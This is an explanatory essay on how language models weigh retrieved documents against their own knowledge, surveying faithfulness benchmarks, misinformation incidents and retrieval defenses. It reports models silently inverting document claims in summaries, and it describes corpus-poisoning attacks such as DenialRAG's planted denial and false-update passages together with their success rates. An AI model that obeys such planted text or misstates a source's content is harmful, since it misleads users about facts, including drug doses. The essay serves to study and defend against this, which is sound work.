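Ordinary training examples teach this habit poorly because the passage and the model's memory usually give the same answer, so the model gets credit whichever it uses. Aharoni and colleagues used entity substitution to alter passages so that the two answers differed. For a question about which country borders both Belarus and Romania, they replaced Ukraine with Brazil in the passage and treated "Brazil" as the correct answer during training. They also included empty passages and passages on unrelated subjects, for which the correct response was that the passage contained no answer.

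A model with 11 billion weights, trained only on ordinary passages, gave the passage's answer for 66.8 percent of altered passages. Adding altered, empty and unrelated passages to its training raised that to 85.0 percent, while accuracy on ordinary passages fell from 79.3 to 78.3 percent. Training on altered passages also helped with unrelated ones. A model trained without altered passages recognized only 28 percent of unrelated passages as unhelpful, compared with 99 percent for a model trained with them. Apparently a model has to learn to disregard its memory before it can recognize that a passage is unhelpful.

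A model can follow a document and still show what it remembers. Another version gave two answers to every question, one from the passage and one from memory. It followed altered passages just as well (84.9 percent), and a user could see when the two answers disagreed.

Later work has kept the altered passages but changed the training. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and a reward strengthens the better ones. They had GPT-4o write passages and questions from facts in Wikidata, a public database, and made 10,000 training questions, some with deliberately false passages. A program can check a short answer by comparing it with the one in the passage. But when they rewarded only short answers, the models learned to copy phrases from the passage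 and lost the ability to write longer responses. So they had the model write a long answer as well, then replaced the passage with that answer and asked the question again. They rewarded the long answer if the model could still get the short answer right.

The trained model, with 7 billion weights, scored higher on average across 11 tasks than GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, both much larger. Larger size may even have hurt performance on false passages. Before any of this training, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 gave exactly the passage's answer 38.1 percent of the time on one test with false passages, compared with 49.2 percent for the 8-billion-weight version.

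In *SI-FACT*, Fu (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to keep its internal representations of faithful and unfaithful answers apart, and reported 6.2 percent better recall of the passage's answer than the best competing method. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) added a reward that needs no answer key and is based on asking whether the context supports an answer, "regardless of whether it seems factually correct". On a test with false passages, training with both this reward and the usual one for correct answers outperformed training on correctness alone, without using any of the test's data. Researchers also continue to release new training data, such as *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a collection of passages altered by entity substitution. Others adjust a model's internal activity instead of retraining it.

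### How faithful models are now

A grounding benchmark tests whether a model's answer stays within the document it was given. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes one of the best known, Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding. It has 1,719 examples, each with a document, a request and an instruction to answer only from the document. A typical example pairs a text about court rulings on medical marijuana with a question about what one of the courts concluded. Other AI models first check that the response is eligible, then that the document supports it.

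The best early score was 83.6 percent. Google has since changed the judges, so newer scores aren't comparable with it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) reports results for 15 models, along with their scores on a separate set of closed-book questions. Scores for five of the models follow, in percent.

| | Grounding | Closed-book |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 74.2 | 63.2 |
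| **GPT-5** | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| **Claude 4.5 Opus** | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| **OpenAI o3** | 36.2 | 57.1 |

Knowing more did not make models better at staying within a document. Gemini 3 Pro answered many more closed-book questions than Gemini 2.5 Pro but did somewhat worse on grounding. These scores are weak evidence of how models handle conflicts between a document and what they already believe, though, because the documents are ordinary web pages and a response can fail for adding a true fact from memory that the page doesn't mention.

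In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a stricter test, PFaithBench, and ran it on 39 open models. The test asks each question twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with a nearly identical passage that lacks the key information. A faithful model answers the first time and declines the second. Most models answered too often. Qwen3.6-27B answered 28 percent of the questions it should have declined and declined 6 percent of those it should have answered. When it reasoned at length before replying, the figures were 57 and 2 percent. Some of the unsupported answers were correct, which means the model had relied on its memory.

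Some of the test's passages contain a false answer, and memory still seems to interfere with these. Google's Gemma 4 31B handled both halves of the pair correctly for 71 percent of questions when the passages were true and 35 percent when they were false. It declined to answer only slightly more often on the false passages, so most of the drop came from answers that differed from the passage's, presumably often the ones it remembered.

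Zhang and colleagues also found that training on more examples with answers made models answer when they shouldn't, and training on more examples of declining made them decline when they shouldn't. If the two kinds of example came from different datasets, models learned to recognize the dataset instead of checking whether the passage contained the answer.

Summaries are a harder test of restraint, because the user has asked only what a text says. Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents and asked models to summarize them. Each document presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair were identical except that one made a claim the model agreed with and the other made the opposite claim. Another model then judged whether each summary reported the claim as written. A summary could include a separate warning and still count as faithful.

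Every model reported documents less faithfully when they contradicted its beliefs, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, reporting the claim as written in 66.7 percent of the cases where it disagreed. The gap was 7 points for the small version of Llama 3.1 and 26 for the large one. It nearly disappeared on political and moral questions, where models have no firm belief.

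Much of the gap came from preference training, a late stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. For one open model, Tulu 3 70B, this stage raised the gap from 4 to 31 points. On documents about safety and social bias, it also raised the share of summaries that stated the opposite of the document, with no sign of the change, from 6 to 47 percent.

The documents in these cases were mostly false, so changing them is not under-deference as defined here. But the suspicion also spread to true ones. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned step by step before summarizing, it reported as written only 42 percent of the claims it agreed with, often recasting the document as a parody or thought experiment.

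### When the document is wrong

The main objection to this view is that it rewards a model for repeating falsehoods. In the training described above, a model earns credit for naming "Brazil" as a neighbor of Belarus, and a judge ignores whether an answer "seems factually correct". A model with a perfect score on altered passages would always follow the passage over its own knowledge. If someone planted a drug dose ten times too high on a web page the model was given, it would repeat the dose.

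A defender of the view can reply that the operator should catch such errors, not the model. The operator is the company or developer that builds a product on the model. It decides which documents go into the context, so it should be responsible for their quality. A hospital that connects a model to its drug guide has pharmacists to check the guide, and if they find a mistake, they can fix it for everyone. If the model overrules the guide whenever its memory disagrees, the pharmacists can't predict which entries it will change. Shi and colleagues seem to assume this division of labor, since they recommend their method for overriding memory with "reliable and trusted information".

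Some developers can already take on that responsibility. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for instance by stating that crabs have never existed, the model may fall back on its training. The guide advises developers who want answers based strictly on the supplied context to tell the model that this context is its only source of truth.

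A model can also be faithful to a document while warning the reader about it. For example, it can report the dose given in the document, attribute it to the document and add that it is far above the usual maximum. Zahraei and colleagues count such a response as faithful. Gemma 3 27B added a separate disclaimer to about a quarter of its summaries of the safety-related documents it disagreed with. But many grounding tests would penalize such a warning because the document doesn't support it.

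The reply about operators is convincing when somebody chose the text and can vouch for it, as with a handbook, a case file or a hospital's drug guide. It is much weaker for web search, where the operator chose the search engine but not the pages it returns, and the user may never open them. The company that runs the chatbot can still be held accountable for what its search returns, but that doesn't protect a user who has already taken the wrong dose.

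## The case for holding to well-founded beliefs

When a chatbot searches the web, usually nobody has vouched for the pages it finds. The second view is therefore that a model should keep a well-founded belief unless there is strong evidence against it. The belief has to be well-founded because models also have many false beliefs.

A model's well-founded beliefs draw on a great deal of reading. Its belief that water freezes at 0°C, for example, rests on thousands of texts by people who mostly worked independently, and a retrieved page is just one more. If the page gives a different figure, the page is much more likely to be wrong than all the other texts are to share the same mistake.

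Someone may also have written the page to mislead. Anyone can publish on the web, and search tools choose pages largely by how well they match the question, so an author can write a page to match. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) notes that a planted page can push legitimate pages out of the results, so the model never sees them. If a model believes whatever it retrieves, whoever writes the page decides the answer. Better training wouldn't help, because the model would discard what it had learned whenever a page contradicted it.

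### A false report of a president's death

In June 2026, someone searched DuckDuckGo for "when did trump die of rabies". Its AI feature, Search Assist, answered that Donald Trump had reportedly died on June 7. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist scans the web, writes a brief answer from what it finds and links to one or two sources.

DuckDuckGo's Search Assist repeated a hoax that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Tom's Guide, in *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, linked the hoax to r/poisonai, a Reddit group with 45,000 subscribers that posts absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. The site WKNA49 presented the death as news, adding that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had told Trump a bite from Vice President JD Vance would bring "superpowers". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644*, Search Assist cited the WKNA49 article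 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said the feature had been "deliberately tricked" and fixed the result.

Tom's Guide calls the answer a hallucination, but Search Assist was repeating a page it had found, as a model should under the first view.

Training data can't show whether someone died after the cutoff, so rejecting the report just because Trump was alive in that data would have been the same mistake as denying Maduro's capture. But the data also contains evidence that every major news site would lead with a president's death, and that bites don't give people superpowers. That evidence should have been enough reason to doubt one obscure site.

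Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has looked for such errors more systematically. In February 2026 its reporters began asking ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini neutral questions about claims they were checking, just before publishing their articles. They found 39 major errors in five months but didn't say how many questions they had asked, so these figures don't give an error rate.

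In most of the errors, a model misidentified a picture or video rather than trusting a document too much. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake photograph of a Ryanair plane window as real. The clearest case of trust in a bad page came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. Gemini correctly answered that there were no such reports, but added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

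Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website debunked the same claims. OpenAI pointed out that the prompts linked to social media posts instead of including the images, so ChatGPT may not have had access to some of them.

Full Fact also repeated its questions after publishing each article, and some of the results count against the view that models should hold to their beliefs. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair photograph gave the right answer the second time, and in other cases Grok and a Gemini model corrected themselves by citing Full Fact's fact checks. Two Gemini models stuck to their first answers about a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission and stayed wrong.

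### How chatbots handle state propaganda

In 2025, web access seemed to be making chatbots repeat more falsehoods. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests chatbots with false claims from the news. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the chatbots repeated such claims in 18 percent of responses in August 2024 and 35 percent a year later. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that between those tests, developers had connected the chatbots to the web and made them decline fewer questions.

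Fewer refusals explain part of the increase. The chatbots declined 31 percent of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025. The 18 percent for 2024 is therefore about 26 percent of the questions they answered, so the rate among answered questions rose from about 26 to 35 percent. Web access may account for much of that rise.

A test from the summer of 2026 was more favorable. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one that assumed the story was true. For example, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, so one leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. The researchers put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web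 access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex).

The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time, and all six rejected the premise about the monastery. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that the worst kind of failure, not challenging the story at all, occurred in 12 of 180 chatbot responses, or 7 percent. The equivalent failure for search engines, where the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood, occurred in 18 of 120 searches, or 15 percent.

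The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. They debunked most of the stories but failed to challenge a story more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google called the questions "rare" and disputed the method, saying many of the failed responses still gave useful context and links.

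Some of the chatbots' answers mixed truth and falsehood. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

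Most of these stories were too recent for the chatbots' training data, so the chatbots probably found fact checks online or judged the sources rather than remembering that the stories were false. ChatGPT, for instance, warned that the figures for a petition in Taiwan seemed to come from Chinese state media. Training could still help a model judge sources, because the model can learn which outlets a government controls without having seen a particular story.

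Judging sources is harder when few good ones exist. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others in which models rejected 93 percent of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76 percent of the others. NPR also found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Claude may have trusted those sources too much, or there may have been few reliable sources on those questions.

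### How one passage can displace a correct answer

In these tests, the people spreading falsehoods mostly wrote for the general public. Security researchers study a more targeted attack called corpus poisoning, in which someone plants false passages in the collection that a retrieval system searches.

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested a version that needs only one passage of at most 100 words. The passage names the correct answer, denies it and gives a reason to prefer a false one, much like a refutation text in reverse. They tried it on eight models, using 100 questions from each of three question sets and five retrieved passages per question. They also tested other kinds of planted passage. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained the false answer.

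| Planted passage | Four cheaper models | Four stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| **Asserts the false answer** | 54.7 | 42.8 |
| **Denies the correct answer** | 83.5 | 53.2 |
| **Presents the false answer as an update** | 76.5 | 64.7 |

The stronger models resisted better, especially when the passage denied the correct answer. But newer models weren't always more resistant. Denials succeeded 52 percent of the time against GPT-4o, 69 percent against the later GPT-5.2 and 40 percent against GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test.

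False updates still had an average success rate of 79 percent against GPT-5.5. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a denial gives a strong model something definite to check against its memory. An update is harder to rule out, because it can be true even if the model's memory was right when training ended.

Adding legitimate passages did little to weaken the attack. On one question set, Zhurekbay and colleagues mixed the planted passage with 19 others, and the attack still succeeded 93 percent of the time against Mistral-7B and 83 percent against Llama 3.1 8B, both small open models.

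These figures probably overstate how often a passage displaced a correct belief. The model may have been unable to answer some of the questions anyway, and the scoring also counts replies that mention the false answer only to reject it. When Dahal and Xiong (2026) tested an earlier attack on Llama 3 8B in *Prevented is Not Protected*, the false answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies, but a second model classified only 35 as endorsing it and another 9 as uncertain.

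### Defenses against planted passages

One defense, TrustRAG, looks for retrieved passages that resemble each other unusually closely, because an attacker who plants several versions of a false story leaves such a cluster. It represents the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers and finds passages whose numbers are close together. It then checks how much wording they share, to avoid discarding a genuine passage along with the planted ones. Finally, it compares the remaining passages with the model's own knowledge.

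This works best against crude attacks. A single planted passage has no copies that would reveal it. *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also notes that passages written by different methods have less in common, and that many planted passages are close in meaning to genuine ones.

Another defense, Astute RAG, checks the retrieved passages against what the model already knows. The model writes down what it knows about the question, then groups this text and the passages by what they agree on, keeping track of which information came from memory. After removing irrelevant material, it chooses the answer that seems most reliable.

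RobustRAG limits how much any one passage can affect the result. The model answers the question separately from each passage, and a program combines the answers. If one of five passages is false, it can corrupt only one of the five answers. In some cases, the method can guarantee a correct result as long as few enough passages are false. But a model that reads one passage at a time can't easily combine facts from different passages.

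Zhurekbay and colleagues tested all three against their attack. These are the success rates, in percent, on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

| | Mistral-7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **No defense** | 89 | 69 |
| **TrustRAG** | 53 | 36 |
| **Astute RAG** | 77 | 8 |
| **RobustRAG** | 17 | 15 |

Checking against memory nearly stopped the attack on GPT-5.2 but did little for Mistral-7B, presumably because the smaller model's knowledge was less reliable. It made no real difference for DeepSeek-V4-flash, one of the stronger models; the attack's success rate went from 60 to 62 percent. RobustRAG depends less on the model's knowledge and worked about equally well for both models in the table. On another question set, though, the attack still succeeded 37 percent of the time against each.

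Wei and colleagues combine several of these ideas and add a second search. Their system, ShieldRAG, first drops passages that share too few or suspiciously many words with the question. It gets one answer from each remaining passage, adds each answer to the question and searches again, leaving out the passages it has already used. The model filters unsupported claims from the new passages, writes down what it learned in training and uses both to answer. A false claim therefore needs support from outside the page it came from. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who has planted enough pages can still supply that support.

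The number of planted passages affects each defense differently. Dahal and Xiong tested a detector that withholds the answer if it finds unusual patterns in the search scores. It caught 59 of 60 replies containing the false answer when there was one planted passage, and none when there were five. TrustRAG reduced replies containing the false answer from 96 to 32 out of 100 when there were five planted passages, but when there was one, the number stayed at 60.

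### What a defense costs on honest documents

A defense can also make good answers worse. To measure this, Dahal and Xiong had Llama 3 8B answer each question four times, using honest passages and a set that included planted passages, each with and without the defense. They chose the false answer in advance and checked all four replies for it.

When all the passages were honest, TrustRAG produced 12 more replies per 100 containing the false answer on one question set and 9 more per 100 on another. Some of these replies may have mentioned the false answer without endorsing it. But part of the increase could reflect real errors, because TrustRAG draws on the model's own knowledge, and a small model's knowledge is often wrong.

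TrustRAG still did more good than harm when one passage had been planted. It appeared to prevent 20 false answers and introduce 20 others, but when Dahal and Xiong read those 40 cases themselves, they confirmed that it had prevented 16 and introduced only 6.

Simply telling a model to be cautious about unreliable evidence made it endorse false answers more often. With one planted passage, the share of replies endorsing the false answer rose from 35 to 61 percent on one question set and from 42 to 55 percent on the other. Zhurekbay and colleagues had better results with a more elaborate method that adds skeptical instructions, but mainly on stronger models. On Natural Questions, it cut the success rate of their attack from 69 to 19 percent for GPT-5.2, but only from 89 to 86 percent for Mistral-7B.

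### True news and settled facts

The biggest problem with this view is that a model that resists planted falsehoods may also resist true news, as Gemini did when shown real headlines from 2025. Astute RAG cut the success rate of false updates against GPT-5.2 from 82 to 4 percent on the Natural Questions benchmark. But Zhurekbay and colleagues tested it only against attacks, so their figures don't show how many true updates it would have rejected.

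The best reply is that a model should resist a document in proportion to how settled the fact it contradicts is. The winner of the 1998 World Cup will not change, so a page that names a different winner should need extraordinary support. A company's head can change at any time, so a model whose training ended a year ago has little reason to insist on the name it remembers. Under this rule, a model would reject a page claiming that France moved its capital to Lyon in 1950, but accept a credible report that a minister resigned this morning.

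To apply the rule, a model has to judge whether an alleged update could be true, and attackers can exploit mistakes in that judgment. For example, a passage might claim that newly found records have changed the accepted birthplace of a famous writer. The birthplace can't change, but historians sometimes correct such records, so the model can't dismiss the claim as impossible. It can reasonably ask for evidence beyond that one page, since other sources would probably have reported a real discovery. For facts that change often, the model's memory is more useful for judging the source than the claim. The next view builds on this by weighing each source's reliability.

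Training data can also make a belief seem more settled than it is. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favorable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of Chinese-language media, and found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom. A model that holds to its beliefs on such subjects may reject an accurate page in favor of propaganda it learned in training.

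## The case for weighing each source by its reliability

A model that resists a document more firmly when the document contradicts a settled fact is already comparing two sources. On the third view, the model should always make this comparison and favor whichever source is more likely to be right about the question, without giving priority to either the document or its own memory. It would usually trust a hospital's drug guide over its memory of a dose, and its memory over an anonymous post.

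### The odds when two sources disagree

Suppose a model's memory is right about 70 percent of questions of some kind, and a document is right about 90 percent. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the other, and that they never give the same wrong answer.

Out of 100 questions, the document and the model's memory are both right on 63, so they agree on those. Only the document is right on 27 (90 percent of the 30 where memory is wrong), only memory is right on 7, and neither is right on 3. They disagree on these 37 questions, and the document is right on 27 of them, or 73 percent.

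If m is the probability that memory is right and d the probability that the document is right, the chances after a disagreement are:

- document right: d(1 − m) / (1 − md)
- memory right: m(1 − d) / (1 − md)
- neither right: (1 − m)(1 − d) / (1 − md)

Here are three cases, in percent.

| Reliability | Document right | Memory right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Memory 70, document 90** | 73 | 19 | 8 |
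| **Memory 95, document 60** | 7 | 88 | 5 |
| **Memory 30, document 30** | 23 | 23 | 54 |

The document is the better choice whenever d is larger than m, but it can still be a poor one. In the last row, either answer would probably be wrong, so the model should say that it doesn't know.

Both probabilities have to be specific to the question. A model that is right 70 percent of the time overall may be almost certain to be right about the capital of Poland and very unlikely to be right about the population of a village in Iran. A staff handbook may be unreliable about medicine, but it is close to 100 percent reliable about the employer's lunch hours, so under the rule the model should follow it there. The claim itself also matters. A usually accurate page that gives ten times the normal dose of a drug is less reliable than usual on that point.

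### When facts change and sources copy each other

A model's memory becomes less reliable as the world changes. Suppose a model correctly learned the heads of 90 percent of companies, and a document naming a company's head is right 80 percent of the time. At the knowledge cutoff, when the two disagree, memory is right 64 percent of the time and the document 29 percent. If one company in five then replaces its head, memory's reliability falls to 72 percent (80 percent of 90). The document is no more reliable than before, but it is now right in 53 percent of disagreements and memory in 34 percent.

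The assumption of independent errors often fails because models learn from the same web that search engines search, so a popular mistake can be in both the training data and the retrieved page. In the first example, if memory and the document make the same mistake on 8 of the 100 questions, the document has only 2 other errors and memory has 22. If none of those overlap, the two disagree on 24 questions, and the document is right on 22 of them, or 92 percent. Under the original assumptions, agreement guaranteed a right answer, but now 8 of the 76 answers they agree on, about one in ten, are wrong. A model that treats a matching page as confirmation will be too confident.

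Writers also copy from each other's documents. Five news sites that reprinted the same agency story provide little more evidence than one of them would alone, and much less than five sites that each sent a reporter.

### How confidence and plausibility affected GPT-4o

Wu and colleagues built *ClashEval* in 2024 to measure how models choose between a document and what they already believe. It has 1,294 questions about drug doses, Olympic records, recent news, dates, names and places, each with a text that contains the answer. The researchers altered the answers in the texts by graded amounts, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century. They gave names a slight, a significant and a comical change, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

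Models adopted altered figures less often when the alteration was larger. For example, without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 milligrams as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, while the figure in the reference text was 30. It accepted 30 from the original text and 45 from an altered one, but kept its answer of 20 when the figure was changed to 3, 12 or 300. Rejecting the most extreme figures makes sense under the rule, but it still leaves users exposed to plausible errors, and a dose 50% above the maximum could do harm.

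Models were also less likely to adopt a document's answer when they were more confident in their own. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the words of its closed-book answer. For every 10 points of extra confidence, adoption fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. That is a weak response, because adoption would fall by 10 points if documents ranged evenly from 0 to 100 percent reliable and a model with accurate confidence always chose the more reliable source.

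The researchers then chose between the model's closed-book answer and its answer after reading the document by keeping whichever had the higher average probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy, on cases where either memory or the document was right, from 61.5 to 69.3 percent. But the raw probabilities weren't really comparable, because almost all answers given with a document had high ones. Ranking each answer's probability against others of the same type, closed-book or with a document, and comparing the ranks raised accuracy to 75.4 percent. Switching back to the closed-book answer at random, at a rate that rejected as many true documents, gave only 57.5 percent, so the probabilities did contain useful information.

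The correction cut over-deference by about two-thirds but made under-deference four times as common, though from a low starting point. Whether it helps overall depends on how often documents are wrong. The accuracy figure gives equal weight to cases where only memory is right and cases where only the document is. If memory is 70 percent reliable and documents are 90 percent reliable, the document is right in almost four times as many disagreements as memory. At that ratio, the correction would cause slightly more errors by rejecting true documents than it would prevent by rejecting false ones.

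### Measuring how far a text moves a model

Counting changed answers misses smaller shifts, such as a fall in a model's confidence from 95 to 60 percent. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) proposed two measures that capture these shifts. A text's persuasion score measures how much it changes the probabilities of a model's answers. The susceptibility score of a question's subject, such as a person or country, measures how easily texts in general change the model's answers about it. The researchers expected familiar subjects to have lower susceptibility scores. The sentence "Harry hugged Voldemort" should do little to convince a model that the two are friends, while "Susie hugged Alia" might convince it that Susie and Alia are, because it knows nothing else about them.

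The persuasion score of a text c for a question q is

persuasion = Σ p(a | c, q) × log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ],

where the sum runs over all possible answers a. The first probability is the model's when it reads this text, and p(a | q) is its average over all the texts in the test. A score of zero means the text made no difference. Susceptibility is the average persuasion score of all the texts.

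In an invented example, one text states that a country's official language is German and another states that it is Tagalog. If the country is made up, the model might give German a probability of 90 percent after the first text and 10 percent after the second. The average is 50 percent, and each text's score and the country's susceptibility are both 0.37. For Austria, the model might give German 90 percent after the first text and still 80 percent after the second, which gives a susceptibility of about 0.01.

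Du and colleagues calculated these scores for six small open Pythia models, using 122 kinds of fact and a mixture of real and invented subjects. Texts that mentioned the subject of the question were more persuasive than texts that didn't. Adding "Definitely" to a claim made it more persuasive mainly for yes-or-no questions. On open-ended questions, the model with 6.9 billion weights was significantly less susceptible when the subject was real than when it was invented for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact. The highest susceptibility scores were lower for subjects that appeared close to their answers more often in the training data.

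A high persuasion score doesn't mean the model accepted the claim, since a text can also push it toward a third answer. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a targeted score, which measures how far a text moves the model toward one chosen answer.

### Which facts a document overrides most easily

If models followed the reliability rule, they would keep their own answers over a document's more often for facts that never change than for facts that do. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, found the reverse. They used the number of edits to a fact in Wikidata as a sign of how often it changes, and replaced the answers in Wikipedia passages with similar ones. Llama 2 switched to the passage's answer for 78 percent of unchanging facts and 61 percent of changing ones. Mistral and Qwen2 models of about the same size showed the same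 pattern.

One possible reason is that when the answer to a question has changed, the training data contain several answers that compete with the new one, while fixed facts have less competition. But most of the fixed facts were obscure, and without a passage Llama 2 answered only 13 percent of those questions correctly. In many of the switches, then, the model accepted an answer where it had none of its own, which is reasonable. It is more worrying that a model's uncertainty, measured by how much its closed-book answers varied in meaning, did not predict whether a passage would change its answer, since under the rule it should be one of the best predictors.

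Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, got a different result with five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 450 test questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film. The number of Wikidata edits made no difference to whether a model accepted a false sentence. When shown the sentence straight away, four of the five models accepted it almost every time, however well known the subject was. When they first answered from memory, all five accepted it less often for well-known subjects, judged by visits to the subject's Wikipedia page. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, accepted it for 85 percent of the least-known subjects and 54 percent of the best-known.

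Fame is a rough guide to how reliable a memory is, so this is closer to what the rule recommends. It also suggests that a model may fail to weigh its memory simply because nothing prompted it to recall the answer first.

However, fame doesn't always affect how much a model relies on memory. Fouilhé and colleagues compared countries by how often their names appear in ordinary text, and 17 of 31 models clearly relied more on memory for countries with more common names. The effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. Those models were trained on far more text than the older ones, so they may have learned even rare facts firmly. The researchers' word counts may also have matched the models' training text poorly.

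### Teaching a model to choose

In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the term "situated faithfulness" for the behavior the rule recommends, in which a model relies on a document or on itself depending on its confidence in each. To test it, they asked every question twice, once with a true document and once with a false one, and averaged the two accuracies. Their false documents included real Reddit posts whose writers got a fact wrong.

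A model that always followed the document would score about 50 percent on this test. A model that ignored every document would match its closed-book score, which for GPT-4o was 70.8 percent. When GPT-4o simply read the document and answered, it scored 53.9 percent, only slightly better than if it had always followed the document.

The researchers tried two kinds of remedy. In the first, the model answers once from memory and once from the document, then reasons about which answer to trust. In a simpler variant, the prompt only warns the model that the document may be wrong. The second kind uses a fixed rule to choose the answer, such as keeping the answer from memory if the model's confidence in it is above a threshold and using the document's answer otherwise.

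Reasoning worked better for the stronger models. It raised GPT-4o's score by 24.2 points and the smaller GPT-4o mini's by 17.8. But GPT-4o would have gained about 17 points just by ignoring all the documents. Its highest possible score was 85.4, because a false document can't help a model answer a question it would otherwise get wrong.

Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, reasoned badly. When asked which city Richard Daley was mayor of for 21 years, it recalled that he had run Chicago from 1955 to 1976. It then accepted a false document naming Philadelphia, on the grounds that it had no information about his time as mayor elsewhere.

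Huang and colleagues trained the model on pairs of arguments it had written. When its closed-book answer was wrong, they gave it a true document and asked it to explain why the document was right. Then they told it, falsely, that its own answer was right and asked it to defend it. When its closed-book answer was right, they gave it a false document and again had it argue for both answers. The model learned to prefer the argument that led to the truth, and its average score rose from 53.5 to 62.4. On one set of trivia questions, its accuracy with false documents rose from 34 to 61 percent, while its accuracy with true ones hardly changed. It also improved on kinds of questions that were not in its training.

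Later methods compare individual facts or add a separate step for doubtful answers. In *FaithfulRAG* (2025), a model lists what it knows as individual facts, a program matches these to the relevant parts of the document, and the model then reasons about the differences. The paper reports fewer errors of both kinds and a gain of 1.4 points on one set of ordinary passages, where a competing method lost 13.8. *FAITH* (2026) describes a method that classifies the model's state of knowledge on each question, then rewards answers that match it. A second model uses retrieved documents to correct the answers most likely to be wrong.

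### Whether a model knows how reliable its memory is

All these methods need an estimate of m. The best evidence that models can supply one is a 2022 study by Kadavath and others, which found that models can often estimate how likely their answers are to be correct. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites it alongside a 2025 study by Freedman and Toni, which found that models' reported confidence breaks basic laws of probability, such as the rule that the chances of a claim being true and being false must add up to 100 percent. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) lists several studies in which both models' stated confidence and the probabilities behind their answers were poorly calibrated.

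*ClashEval* indicates the size of the problem. The table shows, in percent, how often GPT-4o was right without a document and the average probability it gave to its answers.

| | Answers right | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Names** | 44.5 | 84.7 |
| **Places** | 57.5 | 87.7 |
| **Drug doses** | 57.8 | 81.8 |
| **Years** | 54.0 | 77.3 |
| **Recent news** | 8.8 | 46.9 |
| **Olympic records** | 62.8 | 49.8 |

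Suppose a document that is right 80 percent of the time contradicts GPT-4o about a name. GPT-4o assigns its own answer a probability of about 85 percent, which would justify keeping it. But judging by GPT-4o's actual record, its answer has only a 14 percent chance of being right after such a disagreement, while the document's has a 69 percent chance. On Olympic records, GPT-4o's probabilities are too low, so relying on them would make it give up too many correct answers. Smaller models were worse. Llama 3 was right 23 percent of the time overall but gave its answers an average probability of 73 percent.

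These probabilities apply to words, so they aren't quite the same as confidence in a fact. An overconfident model can still be useful if its more confident answers are more often right, because a developer can rescale its probabilities. But a single adjustment that lowered GPT-4o's confidence about names would make its confidence about Olympic records even less accurate.

GPT-4o and Llama 3 are now old models, and newer ones may be better calibrated. But the value of any model's closed-book answer also depends on how often the model guesses instead of declining to answer when it lacks the information.

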